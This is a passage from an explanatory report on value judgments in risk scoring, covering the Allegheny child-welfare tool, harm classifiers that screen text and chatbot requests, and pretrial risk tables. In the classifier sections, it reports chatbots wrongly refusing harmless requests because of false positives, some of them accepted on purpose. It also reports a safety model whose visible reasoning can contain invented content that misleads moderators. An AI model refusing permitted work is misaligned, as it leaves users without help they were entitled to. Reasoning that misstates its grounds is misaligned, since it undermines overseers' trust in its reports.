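| Abusive injury | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The first three rows are evidence that the scores track harm, though less closely for Black children. The developers included cancer as a check, since a score for maltreatment should not predict it. They found no strong link across all children, but among children who were not Black, the label predicted cancer about as well as it predicted abusive injury, and chance is unlikely to explain this. Some of the link with injuries may therefore reflect other differences between families, such as general health or how often they use the hospital.

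The county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, omits this uncertainty and describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years. Hospitals made a similar substitution when they treated Optum's cost forecast as a measure of need.

### Three children, one result

In 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which does statistical work for human rights organisations, published an audit of the tool, *The Devil is in the Details*. It draws on a near copy of the data behind the second version, the weights of several versions, and three months of live scores from early 2021. Most of the analysis concerns the model in use in July 2021. The auditors did not have the training data for the version they understood had replaced it. They asked the county for comment twice and had received none when they published.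 They are not neutral, since they question whether agencies should use such tools at all, but their main figures come from the county's records.

The auditors give the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose risk scores are 5, 10 and 18 respectively. Someone has reported possible neglect of the youngest. The tool could show the screener all three scores, only the alleged victim's, or only the highest. Under the county's rule, the screener sees none of them. The 15-year-old's score makes the whole household "high risk", and the default is to investigate.

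There is a sensible argument for a household result. An investigator visits a home, not a single child, and the county already assessed every child in a report before it had the tool. Suppose the three children's chances of removal are 5%, 10% and 30%. If these chances were independent, the chance that a court would remove at least one child would be

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 40%.

The highest individual figure is therefore, if anything, too low for the household.

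The scale is harder to defend, because the developers set it by ranking individual children. By design, 15% of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were unrelated, 1 − 0.85³ = 39% of households with three children would include at least one such child. Siblings share parents and records, so their scores tend to be similar and the real figure is lower. Even so, 24% of all reports met the high-risk definition in 2019. The developers could have ranked households instead, but with the same cut point of 18, this would have led to fewer investigations. Someone who knows only that 18 means the top 15% would not realise that the high-risk label covers almost a quarter of reports.

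The household rule also widens the gap between racial groups. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and other families received each score except 1 and 20. Under a rule like the county's, 33% of Black households would have been high risk, compared with 20% of other households. Like the county, the auditors counted a household as Black if the records listed at least one person in it as Black. Household size does not fully explain the gap, since Black households also scored higher on average than other households of the same size.

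A 13-point gap does not prove that the labels are wrong. If courts remove children from Black households more often, for whatever reason, an accurate forecast of removals will flag more of those households. But the size of the gap depends partly on how the developers decided to combine scores after the model had made its predictions. They also reported accuracy mostly for individual children, although staff use household results. When the auditors measured the tool in ways closer to how staff use it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and larger racial disparities.

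### Two correct rankings in a thousand

The auditors then retrained the model without any features from the juvenile probation system. This lowered the AUC from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two fewer correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs.

The effect on the labels was larger. Among families with a juvenile probation record, the share labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. In the county's data, 27% of reports about Black households involved someone with such a record, compared with 9% of reports about other households. The measured loss of accuracy was tiny here, whereas taking the race term out of the kidney equation moved a substantial error from one group to another.

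However, AUC measures accuracy across the whole ranking, and the lost accuracy could be concentrated around the cut point of 18. AUC also can't show whether courts later removed children from the families who lost the label. A better test would compare removals among families who lost the label with removals among those who gained it.

The county says that every factor in the tool has significant predictive power. That can be true even if the probation data add almost nothing, because a probation record may predict removal well by itself but be largely redundant once the model includes the family's other records. The county also says that it left out race because including it did not make the score more accurate. By that reasoning, it could also have left out juvenile probation with almost no loss of accuracy.

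### Treatment records and permanent marks

Three features in the audited model cover behavioural health, the county's term for mental health and drug or alcohol services. They record whether the child had ever used these services, whether the alleged perpetrator had, and how recently a parent had. The auditors found otherwise identical records that scored up to three points higher when the alleged perpetrator had a history of treatment, enough to turn a 15 into an 18. Retraining the model without the behavioural health data again left the AUC almost unchanged.

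These records come from public agencies, so a parent who pays privately for the same treatment probably doesn't appear in them. The feature therefore partly measures reliance on public services. It also counts against people who have sought help, though many would consider seeking help a reason to worry less about their children.

Other features never expire. One records whether a person has ever been in the county jail, regardless of the charge or whether it led to a conviction. It applied to someone in 65% of reports about Black households and 40% of reports about other households. A parent can do nothing to change it. By contrast, the county must delete an unfounded report of maltreatment after about 16 months, and the tool can then no longer use it.

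A serious history can matter for a long time, and training sets how much weight it gets. But the model also had features for months spent in jail during the past one, two or three years, so it could account for recent trouble without using features that never expire. When the auditors removed all the "ever in" features, the AUC was again 0.737. In reports that listed five or more people, the difference between the shares of Black and other households recommended for investigation fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so most of the disparity has other causes.

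### The case for using the most accurate tool

The county introduced the tool because its staff were making poor use of information they already had. Screeners were supposed to review every relevant record, but they had little time and no consistent way to weigh what they found. They investigated 48% of the cases the model rated lowest-risk, only 1% of which led to a removal within two years. They also declined to investigate about one in four of the children it rated highest-risk, although half of the highest-risk children they did investigate ended up in foster care.

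The county commissioned an ethical review of the planned tool from the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) argued that the tool must be compared with the alternatives, since staff will have to make these decisions, and will make some mistakes, with or without it. Dare and Gambrill considered predictive models more accurate than professional judgment or checklists that staff fill in by hand. They wrote that greater accuracy means fewer families wrongly suspected and fewer children left in danger. They concluded that failing to use the most accurate measure would itself raise "significant ethical issues".

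Dare and Gambrill also considered the objection that biased records would produce biased scores, as happens when police search young Black men because they have searched them before. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads to a closer look and an offer of help, not to punishment. Whether this difference holds depends on how families experience an investigation. According to the county's 2024 paper, parents, lawyers and social workers in one set of discussion groups worried that such tools reinforce the agency's role in punishing families. People who see the visit as a threat to take the children away will consider a false positive a more serious error than people who see it as help.

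The reviewers attached conditions to their approval, including staff training, adequate funding, and rules for using information about relatives who are not the main concern of a call. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed with the reviewers' conclusion about accuracy but dismissed concerns about consent and privacy because screeners could already look at the same data. But being allowed to look up a relative's old jail record is different from having software count it every time.

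### What "most accurate" can settle

Vaithianathan and colleagues compared four methods for the second version. Random forest and XGBoost combine many decision trees, while the other two add up weighted features. The developers reported what share of investigated reports each method would label high risk and how often a removal followed. The table gives those rates per 1,000 reports, of which 211 led to the removal of at least one child.

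| Method | AUC | High risk, removal | High risk, no removal | Removals missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.640 | 83 | 151 | 128 |
| LASSO | 0.760 | 113 | 125 | 98 |
| Random forest | 0.763 | 119 | 132 | 92 |
| XGBoost | 0.758 | 121 | 141 | 90 |

Logistic regression misses more removals and leads to more needless investigations than LASSO does, so it can be rejected on accuracy alone, without weighing one error against the other.

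The other three methods perform too similarly for the same argument to work. Random forest has the highest AUC, but LASSO has the fewest false alarms and XGBoost the fewest misses. Switching from LASSO to XGBoost would catch about 8 more removals and falsely flag about 16 more households. On these figures, XGBoost is better than LASSO only if a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the methods also flag different families, so a family's label can depend on which method the county uses. Researchers call this model multiplicity.

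Dare and Gambrill wrote that it was hard to conceive of an ethical argument against the most accurate instrument. That is a strong reason to replace a clearly worse method, but it doesn't help in choosing between models that are about equally accurate.

The developers didn't treat AUC as decisive either. They chose LASSO partly because a simple set of weights is easier to install and check, although its measured AUC was 0.004 lower than random forest's. That is twice the drop the auditors found when they removed the juvenile probation data. Both differences are small, and it was reasonable to give up a little measured accuracy for a system that staff can maintain. The county could equally have given up a little accuracy to avoid judging families by a teenager's old offence. Whether it should have is a value judgment, which the county can't settle by choosing the most accurate tool.

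### What staff did with the scores

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the decisions that screening staff made with those the tool would have made alone. The tool's decisions would have been more racially unequal, and staff reduced the disparity by departing from them. In an extended analysis, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found the same result using updated data from the county. One worker told the researchers that a prison term from a decade earlier had no bearing on the family's present situation.

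Rittenhouse and colleagues call this comparison "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work alone. They instead compared decisions before and after the county introduced it. Before the tool, reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than reports about white children. The tool reduced that gap by about 3 points, and it reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or 48%. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool, which is a reason for some caution, but their result is compatible with the earlier one. Staff who used the tool treated Black and white families more equally than staff had without it or than the tool would have by itself.

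A smaller gap may not benefit families. An earlier evaluation for the county found that racial disparities in opening cases fell mainly because the agency opened more cases on white children. Those cases may have protected children who needed it, or they may have intruded on more families for little benefit. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that children of both races gained, since false positives and false negatives fell for both. But they define these errors by later removals, so the doubts about using removals as the target also apply to their argument.

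A trial in Colorado avoids this problem. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills randomly varied whether staff could see a similar score, and fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see it. This is the best evidence that such scores can protect children, because it measures injuries rather than the agency's own decisions. The Colorado staff saw the score only as information, so the trial does not test Allegheny's default of investigating households labelled high risk.

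Staff in Allegheny often resist that default. Under the first version, supervisors sent an investigator in only 61% of the cases that the tool marked "mandatory". But in interviews described in the county's 2024 paper, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, so they had to guess which scores to distrust. Some reran the tool with altered details to work out how it scored cases. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they often said that the algorithm relied too much on the past.

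The county still uses the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose paper was accepted in May 2026, call Version 3 the most recent and date it to July 2019. But the auditors called the model running in July 2021 "V2.1" and treated Version 3 as its successor, so it is unclear how closely the audited model matches the current one. The auditors report that Version 3 also uses mental health diagnoses. In 2024 the county said it might replace the single score with several, each for a different outcome.

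## Classifiers that score text for harm

A harm classifier is a model that scores how likely a piece of text, or a request to an AI system, is to be harmful. Websites use harm classifiers to hide comments or send them to a moderator, and AI companies use them to screen what people ask a chatbot and what it answers. The developers of the Allegheny score could at least compare it with hospital visits, and a released defendant's risk score can be checked against new arrests, although the police influence those. No later event settles whether a comment was harmful, so a classifier has to predict somebody's judgment of the text, and its accuracy is its agreement with the people who labelled the examples.

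### From a list of harms to a flag

Developers of these classifiers start with a list of categories. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, lists 13, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and "illicit" advice. The definitions contain value judgments that anyone can read. Abuse counts as hate if it targets people for their race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste, but as harassment if it targets another group, such as chess players. Text has to express, incite or promote hate to count as hateful, but it only has to depict death or injury to count as violent, so an anti-war poem can count as violent.

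The next step is to collect labelled examples. For its current moderation model, OpenAI combined real text stripped of identifying details, labels from experts, and synthetic text, according to its *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). To reduce bias in an earlier version, the company filled in templates such as "X is selfish". It labelled the sentence hateful if X was a demographic group and safe if X was an object, such as a black blanket. The company added 69,000 of these examples, so one decision about what is hateful determined thousands of labels.

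Training then produces a model that gives each text a score between 0 and 1 in every category, and a score above a cut point triggers a flag. In the guide's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which triggers a flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which does not. The people running a site for film critics and a site for children would want to treat that frame differently. OpenAI tells developers to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. Developers who rely on the ready-made flags adopt OpenAI's cut points, which are not given in its documentation, as Chance and Chang point out in *Policy Over Purpose* (2026).

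### Four systems and their definitions of harm

Perspective API was long the standard tool. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and offered it free, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

Perspective API's main score is for "toxicity". Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Researchers could record whether people leave, but Perspective was trained on crowdworkers' opinions instead. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) add in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the labelling instructions did not match the definition, because labellers could call a comment toxic for either reason alone. In one experiment, people whose feeds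 had been cleared of toxic content spent less time on social media, which suggests that such content can also hold people's attention. Training on labels that don't fit the published definition is an error, but choosing whether to measure rudeness or departures is a value judgment.

OpenAI's omni-moderation model dates from September 2024 and is still current. The sample code in a recent copy of OpenAI's guide pairs it with a GPT-6.2 model. The moderation model has a fixed list of categories, and developers can't rewrite definitions they disagree with.

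Llama Guard, from Meta, is a language model trained to label text "safe" or "unsafe" and name the category of harm. Its third version, which researchers were still testing in November 2026, has 14 categories from a working group of companies, academics and civil society organisations. Developers can download the model and put different definitions in its instructions, but it does not always follow them well.

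A newer kind of classifier takes a written policy as an input. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, for download as a research preview in October 2025. The developer supplies the policy along with the text, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a conventional classifier has to infer its labellers' policy from thousands of examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could change its policy on posts about cheating without retraining the model.

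### What a score of 0.8 means

The four systems don't mean the same thing by their outputs.

| System | Output | Stated meaning of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Scores for toxicity and several other attributes | About 8 in 10 readers would find the text toxic |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | Flags and scores in 13 categories | The model's confidence, or the probability that the text breaks the policy |
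| Llama Guard 3 | "Safe" or "unsafe", with a category | None, but researchers use the probability it gives the word "unsafe" as a score |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A verdict under the supplied policy, with reasoning | None, because the output is a verdict |

None of these numbers measures severity. A crude joke that nearly everyone finds rude could score 0.95, while a veiled threat that only half of readers notice scores 0.5. A site with a single cut point of 0.8 would remove the joke and leave the threat. A separate category for threats helps only if the site gives it a lower cut point.

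Perspective's predictions of how readers will see a comment are based on its training data. Between three and ten crowdworkers rated each comment, and the comment's training label was the share who called it toxic, according to *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023). A comment that six out of ten found toxic was labelled 0.6.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the finished scores cannot be read as the chance that a comment is toxic, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of toxicity in such a dataset, that score is four times as common among toxic comments as among harmless ones. On a site where only 2.7% of comments are toxic, the odds that a comment with this score is toxic are 4 × 0.027/0.973, or about 0.11, which is a chance of about 10%.

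*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports an older test that supports the same conclusion. Researchers sorted comments by their Perspective score and asked people to rate them. The comments that raters found toxic never outnumbered those they found benign, even among comments that scored above 0.9. Perspective gave "holy shit, you are perfect!" a score of 0.83, although every rater found it not at all toxic.

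OpenAI's guide describes the scores as the model's confidence that the text belongs in a category. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says OpenAI calibrated them to reflect the probability that content violates its policies. The two descriptions agree if the calibration holds. But even if the scores are perfectly calibrated, treating them as probabilities of a violation means accepting somebody's reading of the policy as the right one.

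The meaning of a score can also change without notice. Researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Unlike the prison bureau's changes to PATTERN, this happened without any change to the cut point, because the later version scored the same text differently. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its model, so policies that rely on particular scores may need adjusting.

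Perspective's judgments will also remain in other systems after the service ends. Researchers used its scores to label training data for other classifiers, then tested how well those classifiers agreed with it. Google and other companies used it to remove text it rated toxic from language models' training data. Hartmann and colleagues note that it flagged African American English and text about LGBT people too often, so this filtering removed more of both.

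### Who finds a text harmful

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, ran two studies of how people's beliefs affect their labels. In the first, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were, and answered questions about their attitudes. The more strongly participants endorsed racist beliefs, the less racist they found the five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, with a correlation of −0.57, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The correlation between conservative politics and the racism ratings of these posts was −0.44. Race mattered less, with Black participants rating these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white participants 3.59.

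For posts in African American English, participants' beliefs were much more weakly correlated with their ratings (0.09 between racist beliefs and ratings of racism), and Black and white participants found the posts about equally offensive. The second study collected labels more like developers do, with six ratings for each of 571 posts from a pool of 173 people. For the anti-Black posts, it found associations in the same direction as the first study's. Conservatives also rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist.

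The researchers then compared these ratings with Perspective's scores. For anti-Black posts, the scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people low in them. That difference could be due to chance, and both correlations are low, partly because toxicity and racism are different things. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect one side's views. The first study is much stronger evidence that the choice of labellers can change the labels. To help address this problem, the DICES dataset (2023) includes dozens of ratings for each chatbot conversation, along with the raters' demographic details, so that researchers can compare ways of combining the ratings.

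Recent projects with trained labellers report more agreement. In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), two people decided whether an AI system should allow, warn about, review or refuse each of 27,819 requests and answers, many involving images. They chose the same action 85.5% of the time. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers each labelled the same 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, using its published categories. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

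High agreement among labellers may only show that they have learned the same rules. *CoPE* (2025), a paper about a small classifier that reads policies, explains that large platforms write black-and-white rules for their frontline reviewers so that nobody has to use personal judgment. Agreement between two reviewers who apply such a rule is not evidence that the rule is good.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between labellers: operational failures, ambiguous policies and conflicting values. Each calls for a different response. A labeller who rates the user's question instead of the chatbot's answer has made a mistake, which better checking can fix. If two labellers disagree about a harmful question presented as hypothetical, the policy may need another sentence. But if they disagree about whether a factual answer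 on sexual behaviour is acceptable, more care won't make them agree, and somebody has to choose between their values.

### Three ways to combine ten labels

Suppose ten people label three posts for a website. Eight of the people belong to group A and two to group B, a minority with its own slang. The site removes a post if the combined share of "harmful" labels is over 50%, except under the last rule, which removes a post if anyone objects.

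| Post | "Harmful" in group A | "Harmful" in group B | Majority vote | Equal group weight | Any objection counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at group B | 2 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 40%, keep | 62.5%, remove | Remove |
| Slang used in group B | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 60%, remove | 37.5%, keep | Remove |
| Mild swearing | 1 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 10%, keep | 6%, keep | Remove |

Equal group weight averages the two groups' shares, so the first post gets (25% + 100%)/2 = 62.5%. Under majority vote, the insult to group B stays up and the group's slang is removed. Equal group weight reverses both results by counting each member of group B four times as much as each member of group A. This may be fair, since members of group B know the slang and are the target of the insult. It also makes the result fragile, because one careless click by a member of group B moves the total by 25 percentage points. The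 method also depends on someone's judgment that these are the two groups that matter, rather than old and young or left and right.

The third rule removes everything. One labeller objected to the mild swearing and nine saw nothing wrong with it, so removing it makes sense only if an objection counts more than nine times as much as a lack of one. That could be reasonable for threats, where perhaps one labeller in ten recognises a coded reference. But the rule becomes stricter as the site hires more labellers. If each labeller has a 5% chance of objecting to a post, independently of the others, the chance that the post is removed is 14% with three labellers, 40% with ten and 92% with fifty.

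Training on the shares themselves, as Perspective did, gives the posts labels of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1. Users of the scores can then choose the cut point, but not how to weight the groups. No cut point can remove the insult and keep the slang, because the slang has the higher share. The mix of labellers is a hidden weight, as the mix of participants was in the kidney equation.

### Harmless posts and harmless requests

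Most text is harmless, so even a fairly accurate classifier can produce many false positives. Majumdar and colleagues gave several general-purpose AI models Bluesky's policy and tested them on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. The researchers judged 2.7% of these posts to be violations. The table applies the reported error rates to 1,000 posts with 27 violations.

| System | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts flagged |
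|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 24 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 9 | 15 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 17 | 10 | 21 |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 9 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 11 | 35 |

Newer models may do better, but on these figures Gemini 3.5 beats the other three AI models however the two errors are weighted. Choosing between Gemini and Bluesky's system requires a value judgment, because Gemini catches 15 more violations but also wrongly flags 15 more posts. It is the better choice only if missing a violation is worse than flagging a harmless post. Majumdar and colleagues summarise the comparison with the F1 score, which weights the two errors equally, as in the sepsis example. Gemini scored 0.60 and Bluesky's system scored 0.22.

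None of the systems flagged any of another 1,000 posts, all from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. This suggests that ordinary users receive most of the wrongful flags.

Classifiers wrongly score some users' harmless text as harmful more often than others'. In early tests, Jigsaw found that its Perspective classifier rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial services by swapping the names of minority and majority groups in the same sentences. In text that was not hateful, naming most minority groups raised the hate score, though sometimes only slightly, and OpenAI's service showed the least bias. In hateful text, the difference disappeared, so tests that use only hateful text would miss the problem.

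When a classifier screens requests to a chatbot, a false positive can make the chatbot refuse a harmless request. Someone who asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix probably wants to avoid an accident, but someone who wants to cause one could ask the same question. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will block about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one. Classifiers can also wrongly flag a chatbot's answers. OpenAI notes that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

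The rate of wrongful refusals depends on who judges them. The two labellers in *Guarding with Judgment* agreed to refuse in 3,213 cases and disagreed in 4,032. A developer who counts every disputed case as harmless will therefore find many more wrongful refusals than one who counts them all as harmful. The labels "warn" and "review" make some of these disputes less serious, because a system with only "allow" and "refuse" must treat a doubtful request as if it were clearly safe or clearly dangerous.

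Companies can also accept wrongful refusals on purpose. OpenAI says that when it releases a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. This makes sense if early misses could do serious harm, but it means wrongful refusals get less weight at launch than a few months later. A user who gets a refusal can't tell which weight applied.

### When classifiers disagree

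Two classifiers will often label the same text differently. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) scored tweets with both Perspective and an earlier OpenAI model, using the highest of the OpenAI model's category scores. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.72, which is high, but many tweets could still pass one system and fail the other.

Two studies compared models' safety verdicts on AI systems' inputs and answers. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) had three models judge answers from chatbots that consult documents. Llama Guard and WildGuard, another specialised classifier, agreed with a kappa of 0.66, while the other two pairs had kappas of 0.47 and 0.48. If two classifiers each flag half of all answers, a kappa of 0.66 means that they disagree on 17 of every 100, and a kappa of 0.47 means 26 or 27. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), the average kappa between Llama Guard 3 and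 two general models ranged from 0.84 in one scenario to 0.44 in another. Kappa can be low when nearly all the texts are safe, so differences in the mix of safe and unsafe texts may explain part of that range.

*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Chinese classifier, traces much of the inconsistency to policy. It found that public test sets and rival classifiers differ in what they count as harmful. A classifier can therefore look inaccurate on a test because its developers defined harm differently from the people who wrote the test.

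For some purposes, the choice of classifier hardly matters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* found that the judges showed similar trends when averaged over many answers, so a company comparing two chatbots may reach the same conclusion with any of them. But averaging does not help a person whose request one classifier allows and another blocks.

### Does a written policy make the values visible?

Supporters of policy-reading classifiers argue, with good reason, that these systems bring hidden judgments into the open. Perspective's effective definition of toxicity was spread across millions of labels by unidentified crowdworkers. A written policy can state that reclaimed slurs are allowed or that insults against politicians are not, and anyone who sees it can object.

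Written definitions can also have traceable effects. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models that each scored above 95% on a standard hate speech test. When the researchers supplied a written definition that did not mention immigrants, one model stopped treating attacks on them as hate speech. Leaving out immigrants was a value judgment, perhaps an accidental one, and a reader could find it by reading the definition. Detail also helped when Majumdar and colleagues added specific rules and exceptions to Bluesky's short category descriptions. The models then flagged roughly half as many posts and came closer to the human labels.

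But models apply the same policy differently. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed about the Bluesky posts. When they disagreed, they tended to cite different rules. For posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions. The policy included both rules but did not specify which should prevail. A site that switches from one model to the other therefore changes how it applies its policy, even if the text stays the same.

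Models also make plain mistakes. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 conversations and asked which rules in a supplied policy each one broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules created exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts. Requiring the exact set is a severe standard because each policy has about 20 rules. A model that judged each rule correctly 97% of the time, independently, would get all 20 right only 54% of the time. Invented concepts are also harder than the language of most real policies. The fall from 54.0% to 35.3% is more worrying, because real policies have many exceptions.

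OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives a similar result for gpt-oss-safeguard. When OpenAI gave the larger version several policies at once, the model matched the correct labels for all of them 46.3% of the time. OpenAI also warns that the model's visible reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy it was supposed to apply. A moderator who reads it may therefore misunderstand why the model flagged a post.

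Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are hard to judge by written rules because the same word can also be an attack. Chance and Chang tested four moderation models and four general ones on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. No system's output reliably matched the community's judgment, and all did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The comparison is rough for some systems. For example, the researchers counted any "unsafe" verdict from Llama Guard as a judgment that the slur was derogatory, though something else in the post might have triggered it.

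Llama Guard also shows that a model can take a policy as input without applying it well. On the random Bluesky posts, its F1 score was 0.14, compared with 0.44 for the general model it was built from, and it scored lower even when given the full policy. Its earlier training probably still determined much of what it flagged.

On this evidence, a written policy shows readers the values its writers chose to state, which is an advantage over a set of labels, but it does not show how a particular model will resolve conflicts and gaps in the text. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A platform may therefore have to choose between a classifier that applies its rules more accurately and one whose rules it can read and change.

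The advantage also depends on whether the rules are published. Bluesky does not disclose the detailed rules its human moderators follow, so Majumdar and colleagues had to substitute rules from the company that supplies Bluesky's automated labels. Hartmann and colleagues add that developers track changes to their prompts no more carefully than they tracked changes to their models. A user whose post disappeared in March may be unable to find out in June which policy the classifier was using then.

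## Designs that report a probability and leave the weighing to people

OpenAI advises websites to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policies. This follows the division of labour in Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, in which one party estimates a probability and another decides what to do about it. Some designers have built that division into decision aids for courts, hospitals and AI agents. Whether it works depends on which value judgments remain in the score and how people use it.

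### A national score and a local table

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how likely a defendant released before trial is to miss a court date, to be arrested again, and to be arrested for a violent offense. The formula is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction draws up its own table matching scores to conditions of release. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the initiative that supports the tool, lists the points for every answer. Here are the points for a hypothetical 21-year-old man charged with theft.

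| Entry in the record | Missed court date | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, these scores put him at risk level 4 out of 5, where the recommendation is release with two meetings and two phone calls a month. If the charge were violent, his violence points would rise to 4. That would trigger a flag and move him to level 5, where the recommendation is a detention hearing.

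New Orleans also had to weigh missed hearings against new arrests. Someone with a 5 for missing court and a 2 for a new arrest is at level 3, while someone with the reverse scores is at level 4. The same score need not mean the same probability on both scales, but the city seems to have considered a likely arrest more serious than a likely missed hearing. The best argument for separating the score from the decision is that a resident who disagrees can point to a box in the table and ask the city to change it without challenging any statistics, and another city can fill in the same box differently.

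Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells a local team, including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police, to choose the release level for every box in the table. The initiative's *Promoting Success* adds that community members should have a say. But the initiative also has values of its own, and its *PSA Requirements* (2022) advises that the table should never include detention or financial conditions. The New Orleans table does not follow this advice at level 5.

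Local teams also have to fill in the table before they know what the scores mean in their jurisdiction. Where researchers developed and tested the PSA, people who scored 1 on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time. Another jurisdiction can't know its rate until it has used the tool and analysed its own data. Without that rate, it can't apply the cut point rule, even if it has decided how bad each error is. The guide suggests starting with the developers' figures and revising the table later.

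A high risk also does not show that acting on it will help, as with the two defendants who might respond differently to cash bail. According to the guide, studies have not found that supervision before trial reduces arrests, apart from one that found a benefit only after 180 days. For people at low risk of missing court, supervision made no difference or made things worse. Yet the New Orleans table prescribes more meetings as the arrest score rises.

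Some value judgments stay inside the scores. As in the Utah trial, the score for new arrests treats minor and serious offences alike. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, a missed hearing counts if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. It counts whether the defendant forgot the date or fled. A text message might be enough for a defendant who forgot, but no local table can be used to distinguish that defendant from one who fled.

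The scores mostly leave out the seriousness of the current charge. Someone with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge can score very low. Under the guide, each team decides whether such a charge should lead to stricter conditions. This separates the forecast from the value judgment more clearly, because people can debate how much the charge should matter without changing the forecast.

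Designers also choose how to word the result. In the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), higher scores meant "a greater level of risk". Current advice is to report the likelihood of success. A 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure are the same estimate, but a judge may find it easier to release someone after reading the first.

In *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020) suggest attaching an error rate to every prediction and leaving the case to the judge when the uncertainty is too high. They hope judges would be more critical of recommendations to detain if they saw how often these are wrong. Someone would still have to set the level of uncertainty above which a case is left to the judge.

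### Cut points for individual patients

A local table applies one policy to everyone in the jurisdiction. In medicine, the patient usually suffers from both kinds of error, so there is a stronger case for letting the cut point vary from person to person. Birch, Creel and colleagues made that case in a 2022 commentary in *Nature Medicine*, comparing three arrangements for AI that estimates the chance of disease from a scan. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes them:

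- The system recommends follow-up if the probability is above a fixed cut point, often one that programmers chose. The doctor sees only the recommendation.
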